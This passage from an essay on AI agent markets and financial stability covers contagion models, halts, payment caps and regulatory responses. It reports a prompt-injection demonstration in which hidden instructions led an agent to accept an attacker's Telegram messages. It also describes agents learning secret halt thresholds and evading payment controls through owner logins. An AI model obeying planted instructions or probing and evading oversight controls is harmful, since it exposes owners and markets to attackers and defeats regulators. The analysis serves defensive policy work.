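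Tomašev and colleagues describe these steps without giving figures, but whether an exit fee works depends on its size and on who receives it. In the 100-share fund used earlier, an investor who expects the other 59 to redeem gets 0.42 by waiting and 1 by leaving. If the fee goes to the market's operator, it must exceed 58 per cent to make staying the better choice. If the fund keeps the fee, about 14 per cent is enough, because each departure does less damage to those who stay. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a very small tax on every interaction between agents, which might discourage agents from sending thousands of needless requests but would not stop a run. A rate limit would slow a run, but that helps only if somebody uses the extra time to intervene.

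### Dividing the market

The controlled market, which builds on an earlier paper led by Tomašev, *Virtual Agent Economies*, would be partly separated from the rest of the economy. Agents would get outside data through approved connections, and a person might have to approve payments or messages that affect the outside world. Further barriers would divide the market into sub-markets. For instance, an agent that runs code would have to go through a slow, monitored gateway to reach one that handles data.

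Completely separating a market of agents from everything outside it would be safer, but the market would then have little economic value. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. They also warn that agents could produce more approval requests than people can check. They want small prototypes before anyone builds such markets widely.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, offer a theory of what division can achieve. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, but the monograph is preliminary and gives only their own views. In their model, each agent has links to c others on average, chosen at random, and trouble passes along each link with probability q. The branching ratio is then b = cq. If b is above 1, an outbreak that takes hold reaches a share S of the population, where

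S = 1 − e^(−bS)

The model was written for harmful actions and security breaches, but it can also be read as a model of withdrawal. Suppose there are 1,000 agents with four links each, and a departure passes along a link half the time. Then b is 2 and S is about 0.8, so one departure has about an 80% chance of starting an outbreak, which reaches about 800 agents. The other 200 stay because, by chance, none of their links passes a departure to them.

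If the agents run on four different models in equal numbers, and a departure passes between agents on different models only 10 per cent of the time, the average q falls to 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2, which makes b 0.8. One departure then leads to four more on average.

The effect of splitting the agents into four separate groups depends on whether they replace the links that the split cuts. If they replace them with links inside their own group, b stays at 2, but an outbreak can reach only one group. If they don't, each agent is left with one link on average and b falls to 0.5. Nagaraj and Lee prove a theorem for each case, the first in their static model and the second in a model where events unfold over time.

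| Change to the market | Branching ratio | Departures after one agent leaves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | about 800, four times in five |
| Four different models | 0.8 | 5 on average |
| Four groups, cut links replaced | 2 | about 200, four times in five |
| Four groups, cut links not replaced | 0.5 | 2 on average |

The result in the third row depends on barriers with almost no leaks. Suppose each agent has an average of 0.02 links that would carry its departure into another group. An outbreak of 200 then causes about four departures in other groups, each with a four in five chance of starting another outbreak. The chance that at least one does is about 96 per cent. With four different models, an extra 0.02 would raise the branching ratio, b, only from 0.8 to 0.82 and the average total from 5 to 5.6. Under these assumptions, lowering b is a more robust protection than relying on barriers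 to contain an outbreak.

The calculation also assumes that a cascade starts with one agent. If a news item makes agents leave in all four groups, the total can reach 800 again. Nagaraj and Lee make the same point about an attacker who strikes several groups at once.

Messages between agents can also spread trouble. In one of the monograph's examples, technical connections give a branching ratio of 0.8, which is safe on its own. Persuasion between agents adds 0.4, and at the combined ratio of 1.2 an outbreak can reach 31 per cent of the population. The two ratios can be added only if a persuaded agent spreads trouble by both routes. If it can spread trouble only by persuasion, a large outbreak would not occur at these values.

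This analysis is theoretical and uses invented numbers. Real links are not random, and many withdrawals don't spread through links at all. Investors in a fund, for example, respond to total withdrawals, and nobody changes course until that total passes the tipping point. Dividing the investors into four groups would do nothing if all four still owned the same fund. The service itself would have to be divided, for example into four funds with separate assets.

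### A shock that reaches every agent

Lowering the branching ratio does not help when a loss reaches every agent directly. Suppose each agent loses 0.15 in an average month for reasons of its own. In three months out of 100, a fault in something they all share costs each of them another 1. Over all months the average loss is 0.18. In the worst five months of the 100, however, a large population loses 1.15 per agent three times and 0.15 twice, an average of 0.75. Nagaraj and Lee's general formula for this average is

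μ + Mp / (1 − τ)

Here μ is the average loss from agents' own causes, M is the loss from the shared fault, p is its probability, and 1 − τ is the share of months that count as the worst. The formula holds when p is at most 1 − τ. Like the second term of the variance formula for correlated agents, it doesn't contain the number of agents. In a simulation with these numbers, 2,048 agents lost 0.752 on average in the worst months.

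Even if b were zero, the figure would stay at 0.75, because no agent caught the fault from another. Barriers fail for the same reason when every group uses the faulty part. Using different models helps only if the fault is in a model. If half the agents use a second model that never fails, the figure drops to 0.45. If the second model has an independent and equally likely fault, the figure is about 0.66, because bad months come almost twice as often. If the fault is in a data feed that both models read, the figure is still 0.75.

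Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot lower this loss and that only prevention or less shared dependence can. For irreversible harm, this conclusion follows largely from their assumption that no reviewer can stop the action in time. Many withdrawals can be stopped or reversed, since an exchange can refuse an order and money can return to a bank. The theorem is therefore weak evidence against halts, but it better supports finding shared weak points in advance, as German engineers did with the 50.2 Hz setting.

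Agents with nothing in common can still suffer losses together if they follow one another more closely under stress. Suppose each agent's loss rises by a fraction λ of the average loss of the others. The average loss is then 1/(1 − λ) times what it would be if the agents didn't affect one another. If λ is 0.1 in normal months and 0.6 in bad ones, the average loss rises from 0.17 to 0.38 in the bad months, even though every agent runs on a different model.

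It is unknown whether real AI agents follow one another in withdrawing from a shared service. The monograph cites a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed their own information in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for financial professionals. Agents told to maximise profit began to follow others when doing so was profitable. According to Nagaraj and Lee, no experiment had tested whether stress makes agents more likely to follow others.

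### Who would run the controls

Reid and colleagues imagine a market, such as insurance or retail energy, in which shopping agents switch together from one seller to the next. They propose a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect, and monitoring of how agents switch across marketplaces, with halts that tighten in steps. Whoever runs the shared infrastructure would apply both controls. The framework lists no control for this problem that a company could apply to its own agents alone.

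A delay gives sellers and regulators time to respond, but it may not stabilize the market. If 1,000 agents choose the same energy supplier on Monday and every switch takes effect on Friday, all 1,000 still arrive together, and they act on a price that is four days old. This resembles the herding on outdated load reports described earlier. A delay is more likely to help if agents can cancel while they wait and if its length varies. With random waits of up to ten days, about 100 agents would arrive each day, and the later ones could cancel if the supplier raised its price.

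The power to impose such rules depends on the setting. When one organisation owns all the agents, it can change or stop them. When several organisations share a marketplace, its rules can require them to hand over data, and the operator can suspend agents. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to order a general shutdown, and common standards are voluntary. Although the Australian government funded the framework, Reid and colleagues identify these gaps without recommending laws to fill them.

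A company can record everything its own agents do and still not see that thousands of other agents are doing the same. It may not know that its competitors' agents run on the same model unless the marketplace requires disclosure. The framework therefore calls for companies to pool their data, and for an identity system that ties each agent to a responsible owner. Even then, each operator sees only part of the population. A marketplace sees orders, a payment network sees transfers, and a model developer sees requests to its own models.

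Even complete totals would not show why agents left. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a general tendency to follow others can look the same in aggregate data as a common cause or a chain of departures. They suggest deliberately varying which agents can contact one another, so that differences between groups reveal the cause, though companies have no obvious reason to volunteer for such an experiment.

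### What financial authorities have considered

In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to trading halts or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She presented this as a question for research. She said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

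She also asked whether an agent's objectives could include public policy goals. Such an agent might have to stay in a fund while others left, at its customer's expense. Few customers would knowingly choose an agent that did this, so a rule would probably have to require it of every agent.

The Bank of England is working on simulations with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank described its testing in a letter to members of parliament, whose committee had accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach. Simulations could help to choose the thresholds that the tiered halt lacks, but their results, like those of the simulated bank runs, may depend on small design choices.

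Payment systems might provide a more practical point of control. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton proposes that owners register the accounts their agents control and that authorities be able to cap the number or value of an agent's payments. Payment firms would flag unusual activity, and authorities would have pre-arranged powers to cut agents off in an emergency. He suggests that central banks could hold the emergency powers and consumer regulators could keep the register, or that a new authority could do both. Denton works at the Bank of England, but his proposal appeared on its staff blog and isn't Bank policy.

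He wanted to restrain agents in general and was not particularly concerned with bank runs. A register would still provide basic information about runs by showing how much of a bank's money agents can move. Caps would slow a run, as banks' daily transfer limits do. An emergency cut-off would leave customers who rely on agents stuck, as Wells Fargo's cut-off could.

International measures were at an early stage in mid-2026. On 10 June the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly, as Breeden's speech notes. On 17 June the leaders of the G7 countries asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, including in finance. Neither step made a halt, a cap or a register mandatory. The UK Treasury planned to consult on how payment rules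 should adapt to AI agents.

### False alarms and services that others need

Any automatic halt will sometimes stop a healthy market. Suppose a monitor checks a market once an hour, a real cascade happens once a year, and the monitor raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of hours. It will raise about nine false alarms a year, so roughly nine alarms in ten will be false even if it never misses a cascade. If cascades happen once in ten years, there will be almost 90 false alarms for each real one.

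Starting with mild steps reduces the harm from false alarms. A short limit on requests after a busy sales day does little harm, while a full pause could leave thousands of tasks half done. Requiring two warning signs before a full pause would also help, but less than it seems, because both signs can have the same harmless cause. For example, a popular new product can raise both the number of transactions and one group's use of resources.

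Agents may also be right to leave together. If a payment service has been hacked, a halt that traps their owners' money there makes the loss worse. None of the warning signs that Tomašev and colleagues list would distinguish a justified exit from a run on a sound service. A person would have to investigate which it was, and customers would be unable to withdraw their money in the meantime. Evidence on trading halts suggests that an open-ended pause also gives agents a reason to leave before it starts.

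One partial safeguard is to hide what triggers a halt. Reid and colleagues want to keep the thresholds for protecting shared resources secret so that agents can't exploit them, and Tomašev and colleagues would withhold details of the monitoring system from agents for the same reason. But secrecy makes it hard for companies to plan for a halt or challenge a mistaken one. Agents that go through several halts may also learn roughly where the threshold lies.

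A halt that applies only to agents can remove the buy orders that were supporting the price. Suppose traders want to buy 100 contracts in the next minute and sell 80, and agents account for 90 of the contracts to be bought and 40 of those to be sold. If the operator stops only the agents, the market is left with orders to buy 10 contracts and sell 40, and the price falls. The five-second pause of May 2010 avoided this problem by stopping both people and programs.

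The full pause in *Distributional AGI Safety* exempts essential activity, so somebody must decide in advance what is essential. Paying wages or ordering medicine would presumably qualify, but every company has a reason to claim the exemption. A pause could also interrupt work that agents have delegated to one another. For example, one agent may have sold shares as half of a trade and left another to buy the matching contract. Tomašev and colleagues say that overseers would need to track such delegated tasks so they could stop them all, and have a safe way to restart them after an unnecessary halt. The restart would also have to be gradual, as on the power grid.

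### Agents that go where the rule does not apply

Halts, fees and barriers cost money, so agents have a reason to use markets without them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that safety checks could make careful agents slower and more expensive than careless ones. They suggest certificates that let safer agents charge more, but concede that the risk of a complex task is often hard to estimate in advance. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint won't protect a shared resource, because less careful competitors will take what the careful ones leave.

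An agent can also leave a controlled market without its owner deciding that it should. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent open a new chat connection and accept an attacker's messages over Telegram, a messaging app. The framework's remedy is to limit agents to a list of approved services. But agents with the same short list would all move to the same alternative when one service failed, like gateways that share a list of providers.

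Cryptocurrency is the most obvious way around Denton's controls. He replies that most economic activity still depends on the regulated financial system, so authorities can monitor the points where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. That is a good answer for a bank run, because deposits have to pass through a bank's payment system before they can become cryptocurrency. Such monitoring wouldn't have helped in October 2025, when the forced sales took place on crypto exchanges.

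A register also works only if banks can recognise agents. An agent that logs in with its owner's password would escape both the cap and the emergency cut-off. If only registered agents face limits, customers who want to withdraw their money quickly have a reason not to register their agents.
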